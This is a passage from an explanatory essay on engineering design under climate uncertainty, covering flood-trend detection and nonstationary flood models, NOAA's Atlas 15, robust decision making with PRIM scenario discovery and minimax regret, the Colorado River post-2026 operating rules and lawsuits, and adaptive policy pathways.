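With H = 0.5 this reduces to the earlier formula. With H = 0.7 the error is larger and shrinks more slowly as the record grows. The table compares the two cases for the same trend. Its last column applies the trend to the American River's flood curve, holding the spread and skew of the logarithms constant.

| Length of record | Chance of finding the trend if years are independent | Chance with persistence (H = 0.7) | Yearly chance, by the end, of a flood that began as the 100-year flood |
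|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 12% | 9% | about 4% |
| 60 years | 61% | 27% | about 10% |
| 100 years | nearly 100% | 75% | about 28% |

An analyst who tested the persistent river as if its years were independent would find "significant" trends more often, but many would be false. If there were no trend, the test would still report a significant trend in about 25% of records 60 to 100 years long, instead of the intended 5%.

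Persistence is also hard to measure, because a century provides only 100 yearly values. In *Untenable nonstationarity*, Serinaldi, Kilsby and Lombardo examined 250 streamflow series from US rivers with little direct human disturbance. They reproduced the yearly values from daily records, which contain far more data and give a more reliable estimate of the correlation. Using this estimate could greatly change the results of the trend tests.

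Analysts have some ways to detect change sooner. Slater and colleagues note that counting every event above a threshold usually reveals changes better than recording only the largest event each year, because it uses more data. Analysts can also combine records from several rivers. If ten independent rivers shared the trend in the example, 30 years of combined data would reveal it about 70% of the time. But neighbouring rivers often flood in the same storms, so ten gauges usually provide less information than ten independent records. Vogel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that analysts who ignore this correlation find trends at far too many sites. A regional trend also doesn't show how much any one river has changed.

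### What an unseen trend costs

According to the table, by the time a test is more likely than not to find the trend, the old 100-year flood has become roughly a 10-year flood, even if the years are independent. A levee built for the original conditions would face this growing risk during that time.

Even a slower increase matters over the life of a structure. If the yearly chance of failure stays at 1% for 50 years, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. If it rises steadily from 1% to 3%, the chance is about 64%, almost the same as with a constant 2%. Engineers can't rely on failures to detect the change, because more than a third of the structures with the rising risk would go 50 years without one.

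These figures show why an engineer choosing a design shouldn't treat "no significant trend" as "no trend." They don't justify building for every suspected trend, because higher levees cost money and a trend in the record may stop.

### Do nonstationary models predict floods better?

In principle, a long record should show whether the environment has changed. In *On the stationarity of annual flood peaks in the continental United States*, Villarini, Serinaldi and colleagues (2009) examined annual flood peaks from 50 US stations with at least 100 years of data. They used three tests for gradual trends and, for abrupt changes, the Pettitt test, which finds the year that best divides a record into two different parts. They also fitted models whose parameters could change over time, and estimated the Hurst exponent to see whether persistence could explain the results.

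Reservoirs regulated many of the rivers, and land use had changed substantially in all of the basins. Even so, Villarini and colleagues concluded that it is "easier to proclaim the demise of stationarity" than to prove it from flood peaks. Their result is good evidence against assuming that every river has a clear trend, but weaker evidence against recent change. If the rise in the earlier example had begun only 30 years before the end of a 100-year record, a straight-line test would have about an 18% chance of detecting it, because the 70 stable years before it would flatten the fitted slope.

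Even a real trend improves a design only if it helps to predict later floods. Luke, Vrugt and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, tested this on 1,250 US records of annual flood peaks. They fitted models to the first half of each record and checked the predictions against the second half. All the models used the log-Pearson type III distribution, which the National Research Council also fitted to the American River. The stationary model kept its parameters constant. The nonstationary model let them change over time and extended the change through the second half. An "updated stationary" model let them change during the first half, then held them at the values they had reached by its end.

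The stationary model gave the best predictions overall, and extending the trend was rarely the best choice. But where physical changes in the basin, such as those caused by human activity, had affected floods during the first half, the updated stationary model was strongly preferred to both alternatives. In those basins the old record was misleading about present conditions, but that didn't justify assuming the change would continue at the same rate.

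Preliminary results from the same project had been more favourable to extrapolation. In *Flood Risk Analysis Using Non-Stationary Models*, Luke, Sanders and colleagues (2015) used 1,548 records and found that the stationary model predicted better in about 70% of those with a trend. Among records with a trend that were longer than 55 years, however, the nonstationary model always did better. It also improved markedly when they identified changing basins from the runoff coefficient, the share of rainfall that reaches the river, instead of from the flood peaks. These results fit the power calculation, in which short records rarely reveal a trend and information about its cause helps.

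Split-record tests can't fully settle the question for future design. They check predictions against past floods, and if the effect of warming is growing, past decades contain less of it than coming ones will. The tests are also least informative about the rarest floods. If a 100-year flood has a constant 1% chance of occurring each year, a 40-year evaluation period has only about a one-in-three chance of including at least one.

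*Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions*, by Berton and Rahmani (2025), tests a simpler remedy on 84 US gauges with more than 100 years of records each, 18 of them on minimally disturbed rivers. Where the Pettitt test found a significant change, the researchers split the record at that year and fitted a log-Pearson type III curve to each part. At most of the minimally disturbed sites, the later part gave the highest flood estimates, which they attribute to recent changes in climate. At several of the other sites, the earlier part gave higher estimates, so human disturbance can mask the effect of climate.

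Berton and Rahmani conclude that using the segment with the least nonstationarity gives more reliable estimates, but only for floods up to the 25-year flood. Splitting the record leaves fewer data for estimating rare events, so the method is less useful to a levee designer who needs the 100-year flood. Persistence can also mislead a search for abrupt changes. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari generated a stationary series by computer that jumps from one level to another, and such a search would probably split it even though the rules that generate it never change.

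Using only the recent part of a record also has some theoretical support. Vogel and Vogel (2020), in *Nonstationary or Stationary Frequency Analysis?*, compared ways of estimating the mean annual flood. The average of the whole record had a smaller average squared error than a fitted trend only when the trend's p-value was above about 17%. In a one-sided test, that p-value corresponds to a slope of about one standard error, the break-even point in the previous section's calculation. When the p-value was above about 5%, an average over the best recent portion of the record was generally better than the fitted trend.

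In the example with a rise of s/60 a year, the best window for estimating the present mean is about 19 years. After 30 years of data, the typical error is 0.28s with this window, 0.31s with the average of the whole record and 0.37s with the fitted line. After 60 years, the line's error is 0.26s, slightly smaller than the window's, while the error of the whole-record average is 0.52s. Choosing the best window requires knowing the slope, but a short record is not enough to estimate it with any confidence.

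These results support using nonstationary models fairly cautiously. Vogel and Kroll (2020) advise against choosing one from flow records alone, without a clear physical understanding of the cause. But where documented changes in land use or water infrastructure have obviously altered a river, they consider it imperative to update the design flood.

### What official standards require

Official practice still mostly uses stationary methods to analyse records. The US standard for estimating floods is Bulletin 17C, a federal guideline that the US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes. USGS's *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* describes stationarity as a primary assumption of this kind of analysis.

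The working group behind Bulletin 17C didn't evaluate methods for trends that last several decades, and called the matter "a seriously unresolved problem" (quoted in Luxford and Faulkner, 2020, *Recommendations for future research and practice on non-stationarity in UK flooding*). If an analyst finds such a trend, the bulletin recommends investigating the physical cause, but it gives no procedure for adjusting the design flood. By 2020, the US Army Corps of Engineers had a web tool for detecting nonstationarity but hadn't issued guidance on how to allow for it in an estimate.

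Rainfall standards are closer to changing. Engineers who design storm drains often start from the amount of rain that has a given yearly chance of falling in, say, six hours. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes these amounts in Atlas 14, which assumes stationarity. The first volume of its successor, Atlas 15, will give present-day estimates that account for trends in past observations. For the second, NOAA will multiply these estimates by adjustment factors from climate models to project rainfall up to 2100. This approach resembles what Milly and colleagues wanted, because it bases the projected change on physics as well as past observations.

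NOAA released a pilot version of Atlas 15 for Montana in September 2024, but political decisions then interrupted the work. The Daily Herald reported that the climate projections had been on hold for months after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review in spring 2025. In a NOAA presentation that June, Smith (2025) described the planned full release as a single volume of present-day estimates. *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, later reported that both volumes were going forward. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Good news for engineers* (2025) quoted an engineer, Walker, who welcomed the atlas as a move away from relying entirely on historical observations.

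NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (May 2026) gave September 2026 as the expected date for preliminary estimates covering the 48 contiguous states. A 60-day public review must come before publication, and Atlas 14 remains the standard until then. At the end of October, *One of the most extreme rainstorms in state records* (Schumacher, 2026) still directed readers to the Atlas 14 server. The storm had brought several Colorado stations with at least a century of data their wettest two days on record. Atlas 14's estimates for Colorado date from 2013, so they don't include that storm.

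The same NOAA report shows how much these estimates depend on careful records. Hurricane Floyd brought 11.10 inches of rain to Murfreesboro, North Carolina, on one day in 1999, but the archive listed 1.10 inches. NOAA's staff found the error by checking a handwritten observation form. Missing an extreme like this can noticeably lower a site's estimate, and can also hide an upward trend if the extreme falls near the end of the record.

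A review for the UK Environment Agency selected 144 studies from an initial 10,000 or so. Luxford and Faulkner report that most of the evidence indicated that rainfall and river floods were increasing, while common practice made no allowance for nonstationarity when analysing past records. The review found little evidence on how much the choice of assumption changes the results of a flood risk analysis. The agency then published Faulkner, Griffin and colleagues (2020), *Development of interim national guidance on non-stationary fluvial flood frequency estimation*, the scientific report behind interim guidance and tools for nonstationary analysis of river floods.

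British engineers already had another way of adjusting for climate change. They estimate a flood from the record with a stationary method, then adjust the estimate for the expected effect of future warming. But warming may already have affected the record. If engineers treat the average of the whole record as present conditions, they may leave out change that has already occurred. If they update the estimate to the present and then add an allowance measured from an earlier baseline, they may count the same change twice. Luxford and Faulkner recommend modelling past and future changes together.

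## How do engineers choose a design when the odds are unknown?

An engineer who can't detect a trend, and doesn't trust a projection of one, still has to decide how high to build a levee. The oldest solution is to build somewhat higher than the best estimate requires. Newer methods use computers to test a design against many possible futures, find the conditions that would make it fail, and improve it. Engineers can use either approach without agreeing on how likely each future is.

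### Safety margins

A safety margin is capacity beyond what the best estimate calls for. On the American River, for example, the best estimate of the 100-year flood is 185,000 cubic feet per second, but an engineer could design for the upper confidence limit of 257,000, a margin of 39%. If the National Research Council's flood curve is right, that levee would hold back roughly a 300-year flood.

Reservoir managers use margins too. If the surface of Lake Powell, on the Colorado River, falls below 3,490 feet above sea level, Glen Canyon Dam can't generate power and may not be able to release water reliably. In the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), a federal study of new rules for the river, planners therefore checked how often the lake would stay above 3,500 feet. For Lake Mead, downstream behind Hoover Dam, the critical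 level is 950 feet, so they used 975.

A margin is simple and gives some protection against errors that nobody has thought of, but the engineer has to decide how large to make it. A margin taken from the confidence limits doesn't account for changes in the river. If floods grew by 60% every 30 years, as in the previous section's example, that growth would use up the margin in about 21 years.

A margin also protects in only one direction. Keeping a reservoir fuller guards against drought but leaves less room to catch a flood. When several things can go wrong, an engineer can't just add a margin against each one, and has to find out which failures are plausible and what it would cost to prevent them.

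This is especially hard under deep uncertainty, when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. The Colorado River is an example. In the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), analysts expect a drier river but find no scientific consensus on how likely any given amount of drying is. (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty, the general name for methods of this kind.)

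### Robust decision making

Planners traditionally make the best forecast they can and then choose the best plan for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) say in the RAND summary *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that this works well when forecasts are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or choose a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong.

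Robust decision making (RDM) starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan against many simulated futures, find where it fails and revise it. Each simulation shows what would follow from one set of assumptions, and the analysts don't claim that any one set is correct.

RAND's work with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in southern California, shows the steps. In 2005 the agency adopted a long-range plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and recycled water by 600%. This didn't account for climate change, and in 2007 RAND helped the agency re-examine the plan.

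The people involved first frame the decision by agreeing on their goals, the actions open to them, their uncertainties and a model that connects these. They also have to define failure. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of any water shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

The analysts then ran the plan through 200 simulated futures up to 2030. These varied in six respects, including the climate and how well the agency met its own targets for recycling and groundwater. The plan failed in about 120 of them. The analysts chose the futures to cover a wide range of assumptions, not to reflect how likely each one was, so this result doesn't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

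The next step is scenario discovery, a statistical search for the conditions that distinguish futures where a plan fails from those where it succeeds. In this case, three conditions had to occur together. Rain and snowfall had to drop by at least 10%, the share of that water soaking into the region's aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. If any one was missing, the plan generally did fairly well.

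The agency could then compare ways to reduce this weakness. If it kept the same early investments but checked the gap between supply and demand every five years, and took further action when the gap grew too large, failures fell from 120 to about 30. Making every proposed improvement at once removed almost all the failures but was the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose to combine the five-yearly checks with more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, which left 25 failures.

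RDM showed the agency what each option would gain. The analysts lacked good data on costs, though, and had to rank the options by how difficult they seemed, so RDM didn't prove that the agency had chosen the best plan. According to Lempert and colleagues, RDM won support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change, because nobody had to accept a particular forecast.

### How scenario discovery finds a failure region

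The Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) is a widely used algorithm for scenario discovery. It searches for a "box", a set of simple limits on the uncertain quantities within which most cases are failures.

Suppose analysts test a water plan in 600 futures. The change in rainfall is spread evenly from a 20% fall to a 10% rise, and demand growth from zero to 50%. The plan fails in the 100 futures where rainfall falls by more than 10% and demand grows by more than 25%. The analysts don't know this rule, and have only a list of the 600 runs and their results.

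PRIM starts with a box around all 600 futures, of which 17% are failures. It tries cutting a thin slice off each side, such as the wettest 5% of futures, the driest 5%, or the 5% with the least growth in demand. Cutting the wettest 30 futures would remove no failures, so the share of failures would rise to 100 out of 570, or 17.5%. Cutting the driest 30 would remove about 15 failures and lower the share to about 15%. The algorithm makes whichever cut leaves the highest share of failures, then repeats the process on the smaller box.

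After the cuts remove every future in which rainfall drops by less than 10%, 200 futures remain, and half are failures. After they also remove those in which demand grows by less than 25%, 100 remain, and all are failures. The limits of this last box, a rainfall drop of at least 10% and demand growth of at least 25%, are the rule the analysts were looking for. The method is "patient" because it removes a little at a time, which limits the effect of one poor cut.

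In real studies the edge of the failure region is rarely this sharp, and analysts have to balance two measures. Density is the share of futures in the box that are failures, and coverage is the share of all failures that are in the box. A box defined only by the 10% fall in rainfall has 100% coverage but 50% density, so half of the futures it flags are false alarms. Also requiring demand to grow by more than 37.5% raises density to 100% but lowers coverage to 50%, so the box misses half of the failures.

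A box fits some failure regions poorly. If a plan fails whenever demand exceeds supply, a small drop in rainfall with high demand can be as bad as a large drop with moderate demand. The failure region then has a sloping edge, so a box leaves out some failures or includes some successes. Analysts often accept these errors because a box is easy to understand and planners can monitor the quantities that define it.

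### Expected cost, worst cost and regret

Engineers who know where each design fails still need a rule for choosing between them. Suppose a town is considering three flood walls and three possible futures. The low wall is cheap to build but allows expensive floods if the climate changes a lot. The high wall costs the same in every future. The third design is a low wall on foundations strong enough for the town to raise it later. The table gives invented figures for the total cost of building, raising and flood damage, in millions of dollars.

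| Design | Little change | Moderate change | Severe change | Expected cost | Largest cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 35 | 90 | 13.6 | 90 | 60 |
| High wall | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Raisable wall | 14 | 26 | 34 | 15.4 | 34 | 4 |

The expected cost is an average weighted by probability. If the chances of little, moderate and severe change are 90%, 8% and 2%, the low wall's expected cost is

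0.90 × 10 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.02 × 90 = 13.6,

which is the lowest of the three. A town that distrusts these odds might instead choose the design with the smallest worst cost. That is the high wall, which never costs more than 30. But if the climate changes little, as it probably will on these odds, the town will have spent three times as much as it needed to.

Regret is how much worse a choice does in a given future than the best choice for that future:

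regret = cost of the design in that future − lowest cost of any design in that future.

The lowest costs in the three futures are 10, 26 and 30. The low wall's regrets are therefore 0, 9 and 60, the high wall's are 20, 4 and 0, and the raisable wall's are 4, 0 and 4. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret over all futures considered is smallest. Here it selects the raisable wall, which is never more than 4 worse than the best choice. (AI researchers have also used minimax regret as a training objective.)

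If the original odds are right, the raisable wall costs about 1.8 more than the low wall on average, or 13%. That extra money buys protection in case the odds are wrong, and they don't have to be very wrong for the raisable wall to become the cheapest option. If the chance of moderate change stays at 8%, the raisable wall has the lowest expected cost when the chance of severe change is between about 5% and 75%, so a town that can't agree on whether that chance is 10% or 50% can still agree on the raisable wall. Above about 75%, the high wall has the lowest expected cost.

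The example also shows why RDM includes a step for revising the designs. If nobody had thought of stronger foundations, engineers using either minimax regret or the smallest worst cost would have chosen the high wall. Adding that option reduced the largest regret from 20 to 4, which no rule for choosing between the first two walls could have done.

### The Colorado River Basin Study

The largest test of these methods in water planning began in 2010, when the Bureau of Reclamation and the seven US states that share the Colorado River started a study of the river's next 50 years. About 40 million people depend on the river. A 1922 agreement allots 7.5 million acre-feet a year to four upstream states (the Upper Basin) and the same amount to Arizona, California and Nevada (the Lower Basin). An acre-foot is the water needed to cover one acre to a depth of one foot. A 1944 treaty entitles Mexico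 to another 1.5 million, for a total of 16.5 million.

RAND first showed the bureau how RDM might work on the river, and the bureau then used it in the main study, published in 2012. The analysts combined possible river flows with six scenarios for water demand and two for reservoir operations, giving 23,508 futures. The flows came from the historical record, evidence of older climates such as tree rings, and climate models. For each future, a model simulated 12 reservoirs month by month up to 2060. Two of the main goals were to keep Lake Mead above 1,000 feet and to keep at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year flowing from the Upper to the Lower Basin, averaged over any ten years.

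Scenario discovery showed that the two basins had different weaknesses. The Lower Basin was vulnerable if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Such conditions had occurred in the historical record. In the warmer futures, the Lower Basin was vulnerable unless rain and snowfall rose by at least 5%. The Upper Basin's main weakness appeared only under flows that climate models projected, so planners who tested the system against the historical record alone would have missed it.

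The study then compared four packages of measures, which included conservation in cities and on farms, wastewater reuse and desalination. One package prioritised a reliable supply and another the environment. A third combined the two, and the fourth contained only the measures they shared. Each simulation added the next measure in the package when reservoir levels or recent flows fell below set limits. In futures with a declining supply, the reliability package and the combined one left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years and cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year.

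The analysts measured regret as the extra yearly water supply that would have kept Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Keeping existing management did badly in dry futures, while carrying out every measure immediately did badly in wet ones because it built too much. Plans that added measures as needed did better across the range, but none eliminated regret. The states and the bureau went ahead with the low-regret measures from the packages.

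They also learned that these measures might not be enough. Bloom (2015) later calculated how the best strategy depends on the probability of a severe decline in the river. If that probability is about 30% or more, the packages will probably not be enough, and the basin will need larger changes, such as new pricing, water markets or new technologies.

The following years were drier than the drought the study had warned about. From 2012 to 2021 the river's natural flow averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year, the lowest ten-year average on record. Smith, Zagona and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning*, cited the drought's unexpected length and severity as evidence that planners on the river face deep uncertainty.

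### The operating rules after 2026

The main rules for sharing shortages and operating Lake Powell and Lake Mead date from 2007 and expire in 2026. To compare possible replacements, the Bureau of Reclamation combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs, which gave 1,200 futures for each set of rules. The bureau's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the aim was to find the range of conditions in which each set of rules would meet its goals and the flows that would make it fail.

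They measured robustness as the percentage of futures in which an alternative met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. They then used the PRIM algorithm to find the river conditions that best separated success from failure. To keep the results easy to interpret, they gave it one of 15 flow measures at a time, such as flow in the driest single year or the driest ten years. For each measure, they chose the limit at which about 90% of the futures classed as successes actually met the goal.

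Under the rules of one alternative, called Supply Driven, Lake Powell was likely to fall below 3,500 feet if any ten-year drought averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The driest ten years on record averaged 11.8 million, so a repeat of the recent past would probably make the rules fail. Planners could draw this conclusion without agreeing on the probability of such a drought.

They still had to decide who would receive less water. The seven states did not reach a long-term agreement in time, so the Bureau of Reclamation added a new preferred alternative to the final study in July 2026. This ten-year framework sets wide limits, such as yearly releases of 5 to 12 million acre-feet from Lake Powell and cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet to the Lower Basin. Within these limits, officials will normally write new operating rules every two years. According to the final study, even unprecedented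 cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs in critically dry futures.

According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*, the government adopted the framework and issued the rules for 2027 and 2028 on August 21, 2026. The Interior Department (2026) announced that both lakes had reached record lows in the preceding weeks. ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026) reported that the new rules will cut Arizona's total supply by 760,000 acre-feet a year, or about 27%.

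Nevada was the first state to sue over the plan, Rodas (2026) reported in August in *Fearing ‘Catastrophic Impacts’ From Water Cuts, Nevada Sues Feds Over Colorado River*. Arizona asked to join the case in October (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). The federal government then asked for more time to respond to Arizona's challenge, Klepp (2026) reported on November 6 in *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*.

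RDM neither caused nor prevented this dispute. The states can use simulations to estimate how much water they must save in a given future, but they disagree mainly about how to divide the loss.

### Do the results depend on which futures are tested?

Minimax regret depends on which futures are listed, so adding one can change the choice. Suppose the town adds a future with extreme change, in which the low wall costs 150 and the high wall 60. The raisable wall costs 90 because the town can't raise it fast enough. The raisable wall's largest regret is now 30 and the high wall's is still 20, so the high wall becomes the minimax regret choice, even if everyone thinks extreme change is very unlikely.

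McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, measured how much such choices matter in the Lake Problem, a standard hypothetical case in which a town releases pollution into a lake. Cutting pollution costs money, but too much pollution pushes the lake past a threshold. They compared 4,611 plans for controlling pollution over 100 years. Five quantities were uncertain, including how much pollution enters the lake naturally and how fast the lake removes it.

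The researchers generated 300 sets of 20 to 100 futures. Some sets covered the whole range evenly, some clustered around four contrasting futures, and some ran from the best conditions to the worst. For each set, the researchers scored every plan on 11 measures of robustness, including its worst result, average result and largest regret.

To compare the rankings from two sets, they used a statistic called Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of plans, and in its simplest form it is

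τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite rankings. If the rankings of three plans under two sets of futures differ only in the order of one pair, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

Scores generally differed by more than 10% from one kind of set of futures to another, but the rankings usually changed little, so planners would have chosen similar plans. How the futures were spread out mattered more than how many there were. The main exceptions to the stable rankings were three measures that depend on the shape of the distribution of results, such as its skew. Rankings by best-case reliability were also unstable, because almost every plan was 100% reliable in some favourable future, so most plans tied for first place.

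This is good evidence that an analyst doesn't need a perfect sample to compare plans, at least in a problem like this one. McPhail and colleagues caution that their specific results probably apply only to this case. All 300 sets also came from the same ranges of the five uncertain quantities, so the study tested different ways of sampling those ranges but not what happens when the ranges are too narrow.

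McPhail and colleagues describe an earlier airport-planning experiment that did vary the range of futures. A fixed plan performed better than an adaptive one when the futures covered a narrow range of passenger demand, and worse when they covered a wide range. The extreme future in the wall example has a similar effect. Planners should therefore worry more about leaving out a whole class of futures than about exactly how they sample the ones they have thought of.

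Earlier planners on the Colorado River often relied on the index sequential method, which replays the historical record from different starting years and so never includes a year drier than the driest one measured. Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025) reported that the bureau's new flow data differed significantly from the data behind the 2007 rules. Even so, when the draft study came out in January 2026, some experts objected that its flow estimates didn't allow for future scarcity caused by climate change, according to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026).

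The Bureau of Reclamation's simulated futures extend well beyond the record. The final study reports separate results for critically dry futures, in which the average flow from 2027 to 2036 is 15% to 42% below that of the driest ten years measured. The bureau's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) also examines how other assumptions about Upper Basin demand would affect the results. Such checks make planners less likely to overlook an important future, but they can't rule that out, because a simulation covers only the processes someone has put into the model.

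Testing more futures also takes more computing time. *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Bonham, 2023) evaluated rules for operating Lake Mead in 500 futures and developed a way to check whether a smaller sample would identify the same rules as the most robust. A smaller sample can save computing time, but it can't cover conditions missing from the original 500 futures.

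### Which measure of robustness should planners use?

The flood wall example shows that reasonable rules can lead to different designs from the same table. Counting successes, as the bureau did on the Colorado, has the same problem because the result depends on how planners define success. If the town limits the total cost to 30, the high wall succeeds in all three futures and the raisable wall in two. With a limit of 26, the raisable wall still succeeds in two, but the high wall fails in all three.

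One reply is that the measures disagree because they measure different things. A town that would go bankrupt if it paid more than 30 has good reason to count the cases in which each design stays within that limit, or to choose the design with the lowest worst-case cost. A town that could afford a loss but would have to justify it to voters might care more about regret. The bureau held three to six meetings with specialists on each resource, such as fish or hydropower, to set suitable goals.

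Bonham proposes that people choose a measure after seeing how the plans score on several. This helps those who don't know in advance what they are willing to give up. It also makes it easier to pick the measure that favours the plan they already wanted, so planners should report the results for the other measures too.

### Can planners do without probabilities?

Critics can also object that these methods only hide the probabilities. Leaving a future out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Counting the percentage of futures in which a plan succeeds gives each future equal weight, so plans that suit dry conditions will score well if planners include many dry futures. In the flood wall example, the raisable wall has the lowest expected cost under equal odds, about 24.7, and minimax regret selects the same wall without any stated odds.

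The objection applies to the Bureau of Reclamation's robustness scores. In a traditional risk analysis, the bureau's analysts calculate the percentage of simulated futures in which a lake falls below a critical level. A robustness score is the percentage in which it stays above that level, so the arithmetic is the same. The bureau explains that its futures now cover a much wider range, and that analysts use the scores to rank the alternatives, not to estimate their chances of success. But a reader who sees that a plan succeeds in 70% of futures may easily mistake this for a 70% chance of success.

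Scenario discovery is less open to this objection. The finding that the Supply Driven rules probably fail in a ten-year drought below 11.9 million acre-feet a year depends mostly on the rules and on how much water the reservoirs hold, neither of which changes with the mix of futures. A different mix might still move the limit somewhat, because the bureau set it by a 90% success rate within its sample.

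Planners can bring probabilities back at the end by working out how likely a future would have to be to change the decision. This threshold was about 5% for the low and raisable walls and about 30% for the Colorado's packages of measures. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below the threshold.

Lempert and colleagues describe a case in which testing many assumptions changed the conclusion. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a programme that backed private insurance against terrorism. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money, assuming that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing over $40 billion in losses and the share of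 uninsured losses that Congress would cover. In RAND's analysis, the programme saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero. The agencies' conclusion had depended on assuming no compensation, which was not apparent from their single forecast. Congress renewed the programme.

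## How can a plan change course as conditions change?

The town with a raisable flood wall and the Californian water agency that checks its supplies every five years both leave part of their decision for later. This saves money if conditions change less than people feared. But somebody has to notice when the next step is due, there has to be time left to take it, and earlier work must not have ruled it out. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP) is a method that deals with these problems in advance, by planning sequences of actions and the conditions for moving from one to the next. ("Policy" here has its everyday meaning, not the one from reinforcement learning.)

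### Where the method came from

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two earlier methods. It traces the underlying idea to the philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that governments should treat policies as experiments and learn from the results.

The first method, adaptive policymaking, starts with a basic plan. Planners list the ways it could fail, choose what to monitor, and set triggers in advance. A trigger is a value of a monitored quantity at which the next action must start. The method makes planners prepare for failure, but it gives them little help in choosing and ordering actions.

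The second method, adaptation pathways, came from the Netherlands. When new national climate scenarios appeared there in 2006, planners had to revise every plan that relied on the old ones. The government wanted an approach that depended less on any one set of scenarios, so analysts began to ask how much change each measure could withstand. An adaptation tipping point is the condition at which a measure no longer meets its objective. If a dike is high enough for a sea-level rise of up to 0.5 metres, its tipping point is 0.5 metres in every scenario, and only the date varies. The sea rises that far in 100 years at 5 mm a year and in 50 years at 10 mm a year.

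Analysts can then map which measures could follow when the first one reaches its tipping point. Adaptive policymaking adds guidance that the map lacks on what planners should do now and what they should monitor.

### How planners build the pathways

Haasnoot and colleagues illustrated DAPP with a simplified study of the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies large parts of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. Planners first set measurable objectives, which here were no floods in the next 100 years and water shortages no more than about once in ten years.

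The next step is to find each measure's tipping point and estimate when it will be reached. In the scenarios, the sea rises by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the Dutch population, 16 million at the time of the study, falls to 12 million or grows to 24 million. The researchers had no fast computer model of the whole system, so they relied on expert judgement and earlier model results. These are some of their estimates.

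| Measure | When it stops meeting the objective | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manage lake levels more flexibly | 2030–2040 | Little or none |
| Raise the spring level to +0.1 m, using existing structures | 2050–2060 | Little or none |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding region | 2050–2070 | Low |
| Raise the spring level to +0.6 m and adapt the structures | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Raise the spring level to +1.1 m and adapt the structures | After 2100 | Moderate |
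| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Moderate |

Planners then chart the possible sequences on a diagram that resembles a metro map. Each line is a measure, and the stations are points where planners can change to another one. They leave out sequences that make no sense, such as starting with the largest measure, which may never be needed and can still be taken later. Some measures also exclude others. If the government protects the lake's shores by installing large pumps and keeping the water low, it can't also store more water by raising the lake.

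The fourth step is to choose the first actions. Haasnoot and colleagues drew the routes that three groups might prefer: people who trust government control, people who put the environment and equality first, and people who trust markets and technology. The routes began similarly and diverged later, so the groups could agree to start with more flexible lake levels and more efficient water use without settling their whole disagreement.

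The first actions must also keep later ones possible. The study found no need for a large rise in the lake's level before about 2080, but houses on low ground by the shore could make a later rise very difficult. The researchers therefore suggested planning rules that would allow only adaptable buildings outside the dikes.

Finally, planners decide what to monitor and set the triggers. A trigger must come before the tipping point, because most measures take years to prepare. Haasnoot and colleagues suggested monitoring the area of farmland and the crops grown on it, which change slowly and are easy to measure.

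Newer model results showed how much the dates depend on the objective. The original estimates turned out to fit a target of one shortage in 100 years. With the much looser target of one in ten years, the existing system might last about 50 years instead of 30.

### The observational method

Engineers who design foundations and tunnels use a similar approach within single construction projects. They can test the soil in only a few places before work begins, so they don't know exactly how it will behave. The American engineer Ralph Peck set out what he called the observational method in a 1969 lecture.

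For a deep excavation, the engineer designs the supporting walls for the most probable soil conditions, not the worst conceivable ones. Before digging starts, the engineer calculates how far the walls should move if the soil is as expected, and how far if it is as bad as the evidence allows. The engineer also prepares a response, such as adding struts, for every significant foreseeable deviation. During the work, the crew measures the movement and uses the prepared response if it is needed.

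This can be much cheaper than designing for the worst case, but Peck warned against using the method where the design can't change during construction. It is also unsafe if the ground could collapse without first moving enough to give a warning, or if extra struts would arrive too late.

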